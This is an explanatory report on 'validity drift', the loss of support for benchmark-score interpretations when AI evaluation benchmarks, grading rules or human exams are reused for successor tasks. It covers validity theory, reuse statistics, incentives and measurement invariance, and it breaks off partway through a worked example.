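# Validity drift when evaluation benchmarks are reused for successor tasks

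## What a benchmark score claims, and what makes the claim valid

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. Building one takes a lot of work, because somebody has to write the questions, check the answer key and decide how to grade replies. Researchers therefore often reuse an existing benchmark, or just its metric or grading rules, to test a capability it wasn't designed for. The score can then stop tracking the capability people cite it for, even though nobody has cheated and no question has changed. This report calls the problem *validity drift*, which is a descriptive name, not an established technical term. It occurs when an interpretation of a score loses its support because the task, the test-taker or the claim has changed while the questions or grading method stayed the same.

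The *origin task* of a benchmark or grading rule is the task its makers built it for, and a *successor task* is a later task to which someone applies it. To tell whether a score is still valid on a successor task, we need to know what made it valid on the origin task. Psychologists and educational testers worked out most of what makes a score valid in their work on tests that people take.

### The parts of a benchmark

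GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, is a convenient example. A problem in its style might read, "Maya has 20 dollars. She buys three notebooks at 4 dollars each and a pen at 2 dollars. How much money does she have left?" A language model writes a reply, and a program checks whether the final answer is 6.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides GSM8K into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Psychologists call a property like this, which can't be observed directly, a *construct*. The task is to give short free-form answers to word problems, each of which is an *item*. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if it equals the one in the key. Exact match is a *grading criterion*, a rule that turns an answer into a mark. Other benchmarks run code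 against unit tests, compute how closely a text resembles a reference text, or use a *rubric*, a written list of points to look for in an open answer. The marker may be a person or a *model grader*, a language model that marks other models' answers.

Bean and colleagues also look at the claim, meaning what people assert based on the score. Anyone can download the items and the grading program, but the claim is made separately, in abstracts and product announcements. Two people can use the same score to support very different claims, such as that a model solves grade-school word problems or that it reasons.

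### Validity belongs to an interpretation

The modern idea of a construct goes back to a committee of the American Psychological Association, which tried in the early 1950s to specify what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, where they defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

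They explain the difference it makes with an invented case. Suppose scores on test X correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when an examiner tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A tester who just wants to predict sweating needs only that coefficient and a description of the conditions. If the tester also claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone could argue that it measures something else, such as academic ambition, and the tester would need further evidence to decide between the two interpretations. The test is the same in both cases, but the tester needs more evidence in the second because the claim is broader.

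Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American testing organisation ETS, later brought the separate kinds of validity into one framework. In 1975 he separated two questions that testers tended to treat as one: whether a test is a good measure of the characteristic they take it to assess, and whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. Showing that a test is a good measure does not settle whether it should be used for that purpose.

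Michael Kane's 1990 report, *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, then recast an interpretation as an argument that leads from scores to statements or actions, and validation as judging how plausible that argument is. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) adds that more ambitious claims need more support but also tend to be more useful. He also notes that interpretations and uses can change over time as needs change, which comes close to describing benchmark reuse.

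The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the closest thing to a rule book for testing. Its 2014 edition is free to read in the *Open Access files* of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. That edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, and it calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect.

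AERA, APA and NCME say that if someone interprets a test score in a way that nobody has validated, "it is incumbent on the user to justify the new interpretation for that use", with a rationale and, if necessary, new evidence. The test's developer has to justify only the interpretations the developer proposed, but should also warn users about likely misreadings. In one of their examples, which closely resembles benchmark reuse, evidence that a mathematics test places students well in later courses does not entitle a school to use the same scores to promote students or evaluate teachers. The words "if necessary" leave room for judgement about how much of the old evidence carries over, which is still disputed. These rules don't bind anyone in AI, but if applied there, they would require the laboratory or researcher who uses an existing benchmark for a new purpose to justify that use.

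Some theorists reject the idea that validity attaches to interpretations. They hold that it is a property of the instrument or its results, such as a causal link between the attribute and the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) calls this the correspondence account and regards the two accounts as compatible. When a benchmark is reused, a change of test-taker can destroy validity on either account. For example, a causal link from mathematical ability to GSM8K marks could hold for schoolchildren and fail for a model that has trained on thousands of near-identical problems. The accounts differ when only the claim changes. A correspondence theorist would then say that the test still measures the same attribute and that the speaker has misnamed it.

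### From an answer to a decision

Kane's argument has four inferences, which he compares to the spans of a bridge, and Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the comparison. If one inference fails, the conclusion can fail even though the others hold. GSM8K illustrates what each inference has to support.

*Scoring* turns an answer into a mark. Exact match gives Maya's problem full marks for "6" and none for "7", which is reasonable if the claim is about right answers but less so if it is about reasoning. A model that makes two errors that cancel out earns the same mark as one that worked the sum correctly, and a model that reasons well but prints "six dollars" may earn nothing, depending on how the program reads the reply. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to test any automatic reading of answers for accuracy and bias. ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, counts a prediction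 as correct if the right label is among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" therefore earns full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

*Generalization* leads from these items to all items of the same kind. Here ordinary statistics applies. Write f for the model, x for a problem and y for the answer in the key, and let the loss ℓ be 0 when the model's answer matches the key and 1 when it does not. On a benchmark of n items the observed error is

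R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and the quantity of interest is the expected error,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the average over every problem that the same source could have supplied. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together let the observed figure stand in for the expected one: the model is independent of the test items (its developers did not train it on them, for instance), the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. What counts as enough is a matter of arithmetic. For a model that gets 90% of 1,000 items right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or a little under one percentage point, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 92%. Ten thousand items of the same type would narrow it to between 89.4% and 90.6%. They would add no information about problems of any other type.

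*Extrapolation* is the inference from performance on the test to the capability outside it, here from grade-school word problems to multi-step mathematical reasoning in general, such as completing a household budget with two figures missing or making a rough engineering estimate. No sampling formula covers this step. AERA, APA and NCME note that where a test is meant to show mathematical reasoning, someone should check whether the test-takers do reason or follow a routine that works only on the test's items. Freiesleben and Zezulka split the step in two. They use extrapolation only for the inference from one benchmark to other benchmarks, which people can check with data, and call the inference from benchmarks to the abstract task *conceptualization*. Conceptualization depends more on argument about whether the items describe the task and cover its range, and whether the grading criterion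 reflects success at it.

The last step is from the capability to a *decision*. A company might choose the model with the best GSM8K score for a homework tutor. Even if the model can reason well enough to solve Maya's problem, the company would also need evidence that it can explain the problem to a nine-year-old. Freiesleben and Zezulka require a decision rule to reflect what is useful, treat subgroups fairly and do no wider harm. Some of these decisions have legal consequences. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of models in the high-risk class take on considerably more obligations.

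Someone who quotes an existing GSM8K score for a new purpose usually keeps the scoring and generalization steps but changes the extrapolation step, the decision step or both. This helps explain why validity drift can go unnoticed, since error bars and reruns test the steps that stayed the same. Someone who carries a grading criterion over to a new task also changes the scoring step.

### How a claim fails, and what evidence supports it

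Testers distinguish two ways a test can fail to match its construct. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out part of what people cite it as measuring, as when an anxiety test records bodily reactions but not thoughts or emotions. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when pupils who are still learning English lose marks in mathematics because the questions are wordy. A language model can similarly lose marks if its answer is correct but not in the format the grading program requires.

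Whether an influence on a score is irrelevant, or an omission from a test is a fault, depends on what the score is claimed to measure. Reading skill is part of solving word problems, so it belongs in a GSM8K score cited as a measure of that ability. If someone cites the score as a measure of mathematical ability, reading skill becomes an irrelevant influence. The absence of proofs also becomes a serious omission, although it is no defect in a test of grade-school word problems.

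The evidence that speaks for or against an interpretation comes in several kinds:

- Content evidence concerns whether the items cover the range of the construct, which experts can judge by comparing the items with a description of it.
- Predictive evidence shows that scores forecast a later result that matters in its own right, such as how many pupils' questions the tutor answers correctly once it is in use.
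- Convergent evidence shows that scores agree with other measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant evidence shows that scores agree much less with measures of things that ought to be different.

Cronbach and Meehl's example of test X illustrates the last two. The test correlates at .68 with an established anxiety scale, which is convergent evidence, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes it hard to argue that X measures ambition. AERA, APA and NCME treat all of these as evidence for a single property, validity. Bean and colleagues and Salaudeen and colleagues still use the older terms, such as content validity and convergent validity. The difference matters little in practice.

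Predictive and convergent evidence both require something to compare the score with. For a reused benchmark, the best candidate is a *direct measure*, a costlier and more trusted observation of the new capability, such as expert judgement of finished work. (Psychologists call such an outside measure a criterion, not to be confused with a grading criterion.) Cronbach and Meehl warn against trusting a criterion too far. They describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and they doubt that this is a better sample of rigidity than the test being examined. They also recall that psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgement, but by 1955 trusted the test over the teachers when the two conflicted. So if a reused benchmark's score conflicts with the judgement of a panel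 of experts, something is wrong, but the conflict alone does not show where.

### Validity theory reaches AI benchmarks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) uses construct validity to criticise how AI researchers interpret their best-known benchmark scores. It defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that represent some task or ability and that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. Once a community has adopted a benchmark, its members can broaden what they claim the scores show without changing the data.

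Raji and colleagues use two cases, ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Researchers came to treat gains on these benchmarks as progress towards general vision and general language understanding. Raji and colleagues say these claims go beyond the tasks the benchmarks were first meant for. They contrast this with the 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored shared tests of speech recognition and machine translation. Those tests had a narrow practical purpose, and the validity question was whether the benchmark matched the job. They argue that a dataset is always specific, finite and contextual, and so cannot measure a general capability.

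That conclusion seems too strong. Every test is finite, including those that schools and employers use with good reason, and AERA, APA and NCME accept that nearly all tests leave out something a potential user would want. ImageNet and GLUE lacked evidence for extrapolating from their items to the general capability. Raji and colleagues' position paper does not measure how far the scores misled anyone, and they say plainly that they do not deny that such benchmarks are useful.

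Later frameworks focus more on what a score *can* support. Salaudeen and colleagues consider two claims about a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One is that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and the other is that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The first claim is close to the evidence and concerns something that people can measure directly. The second needs much more support because it concerns a construct and is far from the evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues advise asking what kind of thing a claim is about, whether that is the property somebody measured, and whether the inference passes through an intermediate construct. A benchmark that cannot support a broad claim may still support a narrower one, and they consider narrowing the claim the practical choice because nobody can build a new evaluation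 for every claim.

Freiesleben and Zezulka express the same idea in logical form as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, A the additional assumptions and I the inference. Their procedure is to state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. This applies to poor scores as much as good ones. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 models predicted how teenagers' lives had turned out from surveys of their families, and the best scored only 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Before concluding that such lives are unpredictable, one would have to rule out that the dataset was too small or that the surveys had missed something important.

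ImageNet is their main case, and the results are more favourable than Raji and colleagues' account suggests. When other researchers rebuilt the test set following the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but ranked in the same order. The ranking was also largely preserved on several other image-classification benchmarks. On that evidence, ImageNet scores predict fairly well which of two models will misclassify fewer pictures from elsewhere, but are a poor guide to how often either will do so.

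## What gets reused, how often, and why

The ImageNet results above concern image classification, the kind of task ImageNet was built for. Researchers have also used it to evaluate programs that generate pictures, where there is no correct label to guess. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) give this as an example of a dataset that moved from its origin task to a "destination task", their name for a successor task. They tried to count how often such moves happen across machine learning. Their figures are easier to understand if we first separate the different practices that people call reuse.

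### Five kinds of reuse

Koch and colleagues distinguish two forms of borrowing. A research community may take over another community's dataset whole, or it may adapt one, for example by adding new annotations. Reuse takes at least three other forms, which bring the list to five:

- **A dataset imported unchanged.** Image-generation researchers take over ImageNet's photographs as they are.
- **A dataset given new labels.** The makers of First Impressions V2 kept the videos of an earlier dataset about personality traits and added transcripts and an "interview" label.
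- **A grading criterion moved without its items.** Researchers take a program that scores translations by their word overlap with a human translation, and use it to score image captions.
- **A human exam given to models.** A developer tests a language model on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary-school students.
- **A whole benchmark used as the yardstick for a different task.** Someone cites a model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a sign that the model can do scientific research.

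These forms of reuse can weaken different parts of the argument from score to claim. A team that adds new labels has at least looked at the old data with the new task in mind, but that data was still chosen for the old one. A team that reuses a grading criterion may write excellent new items but mark them by an unsuitable rule. When a model takes a human exam, the questions and marking can both stay the same, but the test-taker has changed. Bean and colleagues point out that students sit AIME without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's success on those problems is therefore weak evidence that it can solve problems with large, awkward numbers.

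In the GPQA case, only the claim changes. Epoch AI, a research institute that builds benchmarks, discussed this case on its podcast in 2026. Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, argued that a high GPQA score shows a model can answer self-contained graduate-level science questions, but that the benchmark was never going to show how much this would help a working scientist. Even people who build benchmarks can misjudge what such a score implies. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski, who builds them, said that if someone had told him in 2020 that models would answer such questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than had appeared by the time models were scoring around 50%.

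Reuse can also be classified by how much work it takes. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2024), a textbook chapter on developing datasets, compares three levels of reuse to things one can do with a plastic bottle. Reusing data is like refilling the bottle, repurposing is like putting it under a leaking pipe, and recycling is like breaking it down to make plastic boxes. The chapter's example of repurposing is First Impressions V2. For recycling, it cites a set of single-face pictures that the dataset's makers extracted from photographs of one or more people.

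This ordering is useful for planning a project but of little use for judging validity, because a dataset's purpose can change completely while its files stay the same. Egele and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe a company putting research data to commercial use. A team can also rework a dataset heavily without changing its purpose.

### Borrowing between tasks, 2015 to 2020

Koch and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, which researchers at Facebook AI Research created as a catalogue of machine-learning papers, datasets and results that anyone could add to. They downloaded it in June 2021 and studied the years 2015 to 2020. Their analysis of borrowing covers 133 task communities, groups of papers that share a broad task label such as image generation. Together these communities account for 20,747 papers and 960 datasets.

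For each community they calculated two proportions:

adoption = papers using datasets from other tasks / (papers using datasets from other tasks + papers using datasets from this task)

creation = datasets created for this task / (datasets created for this task + datasets imported from other tasks)

Adoption describes what people use, and creation describes what is on the shelf. The medians across communities were as follows.

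| Task communities | Median adoption | Median creation |
|---|---|---|
| All 133 | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |
| Methodology (such as transfer learning) | 74.1% | 52.6% |

In more than half of the communities, papers used datasets from other tasks at least 57.8% of the time, even though most communities had created more datasets than they had imported. Each imported dataset was therefore typically used in more papers. A hypothetical community at both overall medians would have about 2.3 times as many papers per imported dataset as per dataset it had created.

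Image generation was an extreme case, with only 7.49% of its papers evaluating models on datasets built for the task. Of the community's most-used datasets, only FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, was built for image generation. The community also borrowed some metrics from image classification. Language researchers borrowed much less than vision researchers. Koch and colleagues suggest that language communities may be larger and more coherent, or that text may be easier to collect and label, but they leave the question open.

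They also measured how concentrated each community's dataset use was, using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. It is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally and 1 if it uses only one. The median community's coefficient was 0.60 by 2020, and their statistical model estimated a rise of 0.113 since 2015. They found no convincing trend in borrowing, because dividing the data by task and year left too few cases. The study therefore supports the claim that borrowing was common in this period, but not that it was increasing.

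Papers With Code identified dataset use partly by searching papers for the dataset's name, and it counted training a model as well as testing it, so 57.8% is not a share of benchmark scores. When Koch and colleagues widened the analysis from the 133 larger communities to all 269 broad tasks, median adoption rose to 69.7%, and the figure for language rose to 40%. Coverage is a smaller concern, since the catalogue held 58.9% of the papers from ten leading conferences, and these had received 89.3% of the citations. But the data end in 2020, before it was routine to run one general-purpose language model through dozens of tests built for separate tasks, so the low figure for language in particular may not describe current practice.

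Later accounts have sometimes overstated the result. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 110 critical publications, write that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. The original figure is a median across vision communities and is not limited to prominent papers. It also counts a dataset as borrowed when it moves between closely related vision tasks, such as from classifying photographs to locating objects in them.

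Koch and colleagues write that taking established datasets into new problem areas "isn't inherently a problem", that sharing has been central to advances in method, and that nobody has yet determined how far high adoption rates threaten validity. They consider some concentration healthy, because a community has to work with a benchmark for a while before it can establish or contest what the benchmark measures. They counted opportunities for validity drift but did not compare scores on any borrowed dataset with a direct measure of the new task, so the share of those opportunities in which a score misled anyone is unknown. Their data also mix the two forms of borrowing, so we can't tell how many communities added suitable labels and how many used the dataset unchanged.

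### Reuse inside new language-model benchmarks

For language models, the best figures come from Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 and kept only those that introduced a new benchmark or substantially modified an old one. The review therefore shows how much old material goes into new benchmarks, but it leaves out the simplest kind of reuse, in which someone runs an existing benchmark and draws a new conclusion from it.

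Of these new benchmarks, 42.6% reuse data from existing ones. About as many (43.3%) include new items written by hand, while 38.2% draw on human exams or other existing sources and 31.2% include items generated by a language model. The categories overlap because only a third of the benchmarks rely on a single source. Just 7.7% took all their items from another benchmark, so the typical benchmark mixes old and new material.

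The paper's results give 38.2% as the share that uses human exams and other pre-existing sources, but its recommendations give it as the share that reuses data "from previous benchmarks or human exams". The second description cannot be right if the 42.6% figure for reuse of previous benchmarks is correct, because including human exams as well could not make the share smaller. The wording in the results is therefore the one to use.

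Bean and colleagues also recorded how authors chose their items. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, the authors relied only on convenience sampling, taking whatever datasets were readily accessible. Another 27.0% combined it with other methods, for a total of 39.3%. Most of the rest selected at least some items deliberately, either to cover the task or to meet a stated rule. Old material can be a good choice under either of those methods, so 42.6% is not a failure rate. The 12.3% is more worrying because availability determined what those benchmarks covered.

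All these figures depend on readers' judgements. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged .524, which is moderate on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Small differences between the percentages therefore probably mean little.

### Why researchers borrow

The obvious reason for reuse is the labour of building a new dataset. Egele and colleagues advise anyone who needs a dataset to look for an existing one first, because this can save considerable resources. Labelling is a large part of the expense, and it usually involves having several people label the same item to check whether they agree, which multiplies the work. Labelling is harder still when it requires expertise. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks, one of whom works on mental health. He described training sessions,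 group discussions and several rounds of annotation to get experts to agree on what counts as harm, and said that scheduling alone was "extremely hard". Some data, such as the medical records and self-driving car logs that Koch and colleagues mention, is out of reach for most teams at any price they could pay.

Eriksson and colleagues report that the machine-learning community gives dataset work low status and favours model development. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how the field treats its data, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) call for carefully collected datasets that keep their original context, but concede that these would take more time, money and effort and so would be smaller. The same pressures apply to training data. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), most new open datasets for the later stages of model training rework older ones, and data created entirely from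 scratch is scarce.

Saving labour can't be the whole explanation, though. Most of the communities that Koch and colleagues studied had already built their own datasets, yet their papers often used imported ones. Their own datasets may have been newer, smaller or worse, but the study does not establish this. The same pattern would also appear if researchers were drawn to established benchmarks for other reasons.

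One reason to reuse a benchmark is comparability. If a laboratory has scored twelve earlier models on a benchmark, it can compare a thirteenth with them by testing only the new model. With a new benchmark it has to test all twelve again, and some may no longer be available. Improving the old test doesn't avoid this problem. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, lists corrections, changes of method and replacements across several well-known benchmarks, and argues that repaired or refreshed versions need explicit linking before they can be used to track progress over time. One way to link two versions is to run the same models on both and see how the scores correspond. Comparability is therefore a good scientific reason to leave a test unchanged, but it conflicts with the equally good reason to change the test when the task changes.

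Koch and colleagues say that researchers also have an incentive to reuse recognisable benchmarks because doing so makes their own work look legitimate, even where a less famous dataset would fit the problem better. They suggest that this makes successful benchmarks still more successful, but they don't test the explanation. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, fits it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a paper about searching very large collections of text, notes that developers have used MMLU and a few similar benchmarks to evaluate virtually every new language model in recent years. It also classes 27.7% of MMLU's entries as contaminated when checked against one large training corpus. Companies will also pay for a good score on a well-known benchmark. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high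 score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

Established benchmarks are also easy to reuse because they tend to come with public data and a program that runs the test. Researchers can get a score with little effort, and developers can run the test repeatedly while they train a model. Public repositories make the data easy to find, so it can end up being used for purposes far from the original one. Paullada and colleagues retell the historian Joanna Radin's account of the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which the US National Institutes of Health collected from residents of the Gila River reservation to study diabetes. The dataset later entered a widely used machine-learning repository, and researchers have since used it thousands of times as a practice problem for classification algorithms that have nothing to do with diabetes. Radin objects mainly to the treatment of the people in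 the data, whose health the research had done little to improve. For measurement, the reuse is fairly harmless as long as the claim is that one algorithm classifies the records in this dataset better than another.

The last reason, a newer one, is that current systems master tests so quickly that a benchmark hard enough to be informative has become expensive to build. The host of Epoch AI's podcast speaks of having to spend "millions of dollars" on benchmarks, and Adamczewski guesses that OpenAI spent a similar amount on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. Both figures come from conversation and are unaudited. To build GPQA, its makers recruited experts, had several of them review each question, and had them attempt questions from one another's fields to confirm that, for example, a chemistry question was hard for a physicist. Burnham judges that GPQA stayed useful for about two years.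 Other benchmarks last less long. Adamczewski's own MirrorCode requires a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and models had mastered many of its early tasks before he released it.

Adamczewski and Burnham both think the expense is bearable. Adamczewski estimates that AI tools make him about twice as fast, though he admits that people estimate this badly, and he expects the value of knowing what AI can do to rise with the cost of finding out. Burnham suggests comparing benchmark budgets with AI companies' revenue, which makes the budgets look small. That comparison is reasonable for a large laboratory or a funded institute, but a university group has no such revenue to cover the bill.

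Rising costs make only some kinds of reuse attractive. Rerunning an old question set costs little, but if all the leading models score close to the maximum, the results show almost nothing about which is better. Rising costs probably push evaluators to rework old items into harder ones, keep a familiar format and grading rule, and treat the few tests that are still difficult as measures of more than they cover.

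### Who pays for a wrong conclusion

All these reasons concern the team that chooses the benchmark, but a sensible choice for the team can be a bad one for the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can adapt an existing benchmark in 2 weeks or build a new one in 40. The old benchmark has a 50% chance of producing a wrong conclusion about the new task, such as that one training method beats another when it doesn't. Because other groups build on it, a wrong conclusion wastes 100 weeks of work across the field, only 5 of them the team's own. For simplicity, assume the new benchmark never produces a wrong conclusion.

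If the team reuses the old benchmark, it expects to pay

2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 weeks,

while the field as a whole, including the team, expects to pay

2 + 0.5 × 100 = 52 weeks.

The new benchmark would take 40 weeks to build, so reuse saves the team 35.5 weeks, while the field loses 12. Even a diligent, honest team that knew every number in the example would reuse the old test. If a wrong conclusion were certain, reuse would still take only 7 weeks of the team's time. The team would have to bear 76 of the 100 wasted weeks before building a new test became worthwhile for it.

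The example doesn't show that reuse is usually wasteful. Reuse would be better for the field as well as the team if the old benchmark had less than a 38% chance of leading to a wrong conclusion, or if the new one had more than a 12% chance of producing an equally damaging mistake. The choice depends on how much more reliable the new test would be, and a team that has never compared the old score with a direct measure doesn't know that.

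Teams can have a selfish reason to build a new benchmark if they share the work and somebody organises it. Suppose twenty teams need the same benchmark and split the building work equally. Each spends 2 weeks on its share and perhaps another 2 setting up the test. The total of 4 weeks is slightly less than the 4.5 each team would expect to lose by reusing the old benchmark. Koch and colleagues recommend funding for institutions with fewer resources, and they welcome the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, because it rewards this kind of work. They doubt that producing more datasets will be enough alone, since a handful of well-resourced institutions supply most of the benchmarks that people use.

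### What developers learn about the use of their benchmarks

Benchmark developers are well placed to say when a new use goes too far, but they may never hear of it. Li and colleagues interviewed five developers between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers could list uses they had intended, such as comparing models and holding companies to account, but were often unsure whether anyone used their benchmarks in these ways or at all. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but still did not know whether model developers, start-ups or other groups had adopted it.

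Developers who hear nothing from users can hardly give the warnings about misreadings that the educational testing standards ask of them. They also have less reason to maintain their benchmarks. Four of the five had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, mostly because updating takes time and money and brings no reward. The one who didn't know who was using his benchmark had meant to keep improving it, but dropped the idea partly because he had no feedback. The fifth developer updated his regularly. He assumed that published questions would soon end up in training data, and he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date.

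The developers who worked in industry did not rely on published benchmarks, even their own, when their companies had to make safety decisions. They described continually revised internal evaluations that draw on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour). This roughly matches the cost example, because a company that releases an unsafe product bears much of the damage itself and so has a reason to pay for a test that fits. Other explanations are possible, such as that companies have user logs and academics don't. Li and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and social media, and five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is.

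## How a reused score separates from the capability

Reusing a benchmark leads to validity drift only if the change of task, test-taker or claim leaves the interpretation of the score unsupported. The instrument stays fixed, and it consists of whatever the new user carries over, whether the items, the grading criterion or both.

A benchmark that never measured what its makers claimed was invalid from the start and has not drifted, because the claim had no support to lose. Drift can also be sudden, since a single sentence in a product announcement can change what a score is claimed to show. An interpretation that has lost its support may still be true. If so, comparing the scores with a direct measure of the new capability can restore that support.

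The word "drift" has other meanings in related work. *The Wording Effect* (2026) uses it for changes in a model's results when someone rewords the questions, and *The Moving Target* (2026) uses it for changes in scores from one release of a model to the next. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses "validity degradation" for saturation, outdated facts and contamination, which are separate problems from validity drift.

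### What changes while the test stays the same

Using ImageNet to evaluate image generation changes the task. ImageNet's classification contest included 90 classes of dog breeds, which, as Freiesleben and Zezulka explain, made the test harder by forcing models to notice fine detail. That choice suits a labelling test, but photographs with so many dogs are an unrepresentative sample of what people ask an image generator to draw. Extrapolating from the score to image generation ability fails because the items no longer cover the capability being measured.

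If a team reuses only a benchmark's grading criterion, scoring is the first part to become invalid. Suppose a company marks tutoring conversations with GSM8K's exact-match rule, checking only whether the tutor states the right final number. A tutor that simply gives the answer gets full marks, while one that lets the pupil work out the last step gets none.

A change of test-taker mostly damages extrapolation, because the evidence linking answers to ability came from other test-takers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper against judging AI systems by human tests, compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

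The main example is the personality questionnaire, in which people rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5. The scoring reverses the scale for some statements, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and disagreeing with "I keep to myself" both count towards extraversion. A model that answers 4 to everything therefore scores 4 on the first statement and 2 on the second, an average of 3. In one reference sample, human averages ran from 2.89 to 3.66 across the traits, so the model looks typically human even though it gave the same answer every time. Researchers have observed this pattern in models trained to follow instructions.

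When only the claim changes, the extrapolation step fails, or the decision step does if the new claim is about what someone should do. Sühr and colleagues found a clear example in descriptions of MMLU. The MMLU paper said the benchmark was meant to measure knowledge that models acquire during their initial training. The paper on its successor, MMLU-Pro, later described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", although their creators had never claimed this.

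### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a formal condition for moving a test from one group of people to another, called *measurement invariance*. It requires that test-takers with the same capability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever setting they come from:

P(score | capability, old setting) = P(score | capability, new setting)

The vertical bar means "given". Sühr and colleagues take their version of the definition from a 1993 paper by the psychometrician William Meredith, where the settings are groups of people.

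Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the pupils and half of the language models taking a test have mastered multi-step arithmetic. Among pupils, 90% of those with the skill solve a certain word problem, and so do 30% of those without it. A pupil who solves the problem therefore has a 75% chance of having the skill, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. Among models, 90% of those with the skill solve it, but so do 80% of those without it, because they have learned a shortcut for problems laid out this way. A correct answer from a model therefore raises the chance that it has the skill from 50% to only 53%. Although the problem and the marking are the same, a correct answer is much weaker evidence of the skill when it comes from a model.

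To test for invariance, researchers usually describe each answer with a small equation:

answer to item i = αᵢ + λᵢ · trait + noise

Here αᵢ is the item's baseline and λᵢ, its *loading*, is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Testing for invariance means estimating both numbers separately for each group and checking whether each is the same across groups. *Metric invariance*, a weaker form, requires only equal loadings.

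Invariance can fail between two AI models as well as between people and AI. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models that simulate individual people on a 44-item personality questionnaire. When four models worked from demographic descriptions, each pair differed significantly in the loadings of 16 to 22 items. These figures don't carry over to capability benchmarks, because a personality questionnaire is very different from a mathematics test, but they show that language models vary too much to treat as one kind of test-taker.

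There is little evidence on capability benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that language-model research has largely not examined the assumption that items have the same loadings for every model. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that, as far as its authors know, nobody has systematically tested language-model benchmarks for invariance across languages. Invariance is hard to test partly because researchers must compare test-takers of equal capability, so they need a way to match them. The same paper points out that matching is ill-defined when the groups are languages, because the language affects how well a model performs.

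Invariance is also stricter than some uses require. If a new setting lowers every model's score by the same amount, invariance fails but the ranking stays the same, much as ImageNet's did when researchers rebuilt its test set. Invariance is also not sufficient, since GSM8K could be invariant across pupils and models and still be a poor basis for a claim about general intelligence. When the task changes, we also need to know how the new capability relates to the old one.

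### A worked example

Let C be a model's ability to solve word problems and X its score on an old benchmark of such problems:

X = 0.8C + 0.6e

The noise e covers lucky guesses, misread answers and anything else unrelated to ability. Every variable has a variance of 1 unless stated otherwise. X correlates with C at 0.8, so the test is a decent measure of the skill it was built for.

A company now wants to know D, how well each model tutors. Tutoring takes problem-solving and also J, skill at explaining, which the old items never test:

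D = aC + bJ, with a² + b² = 1

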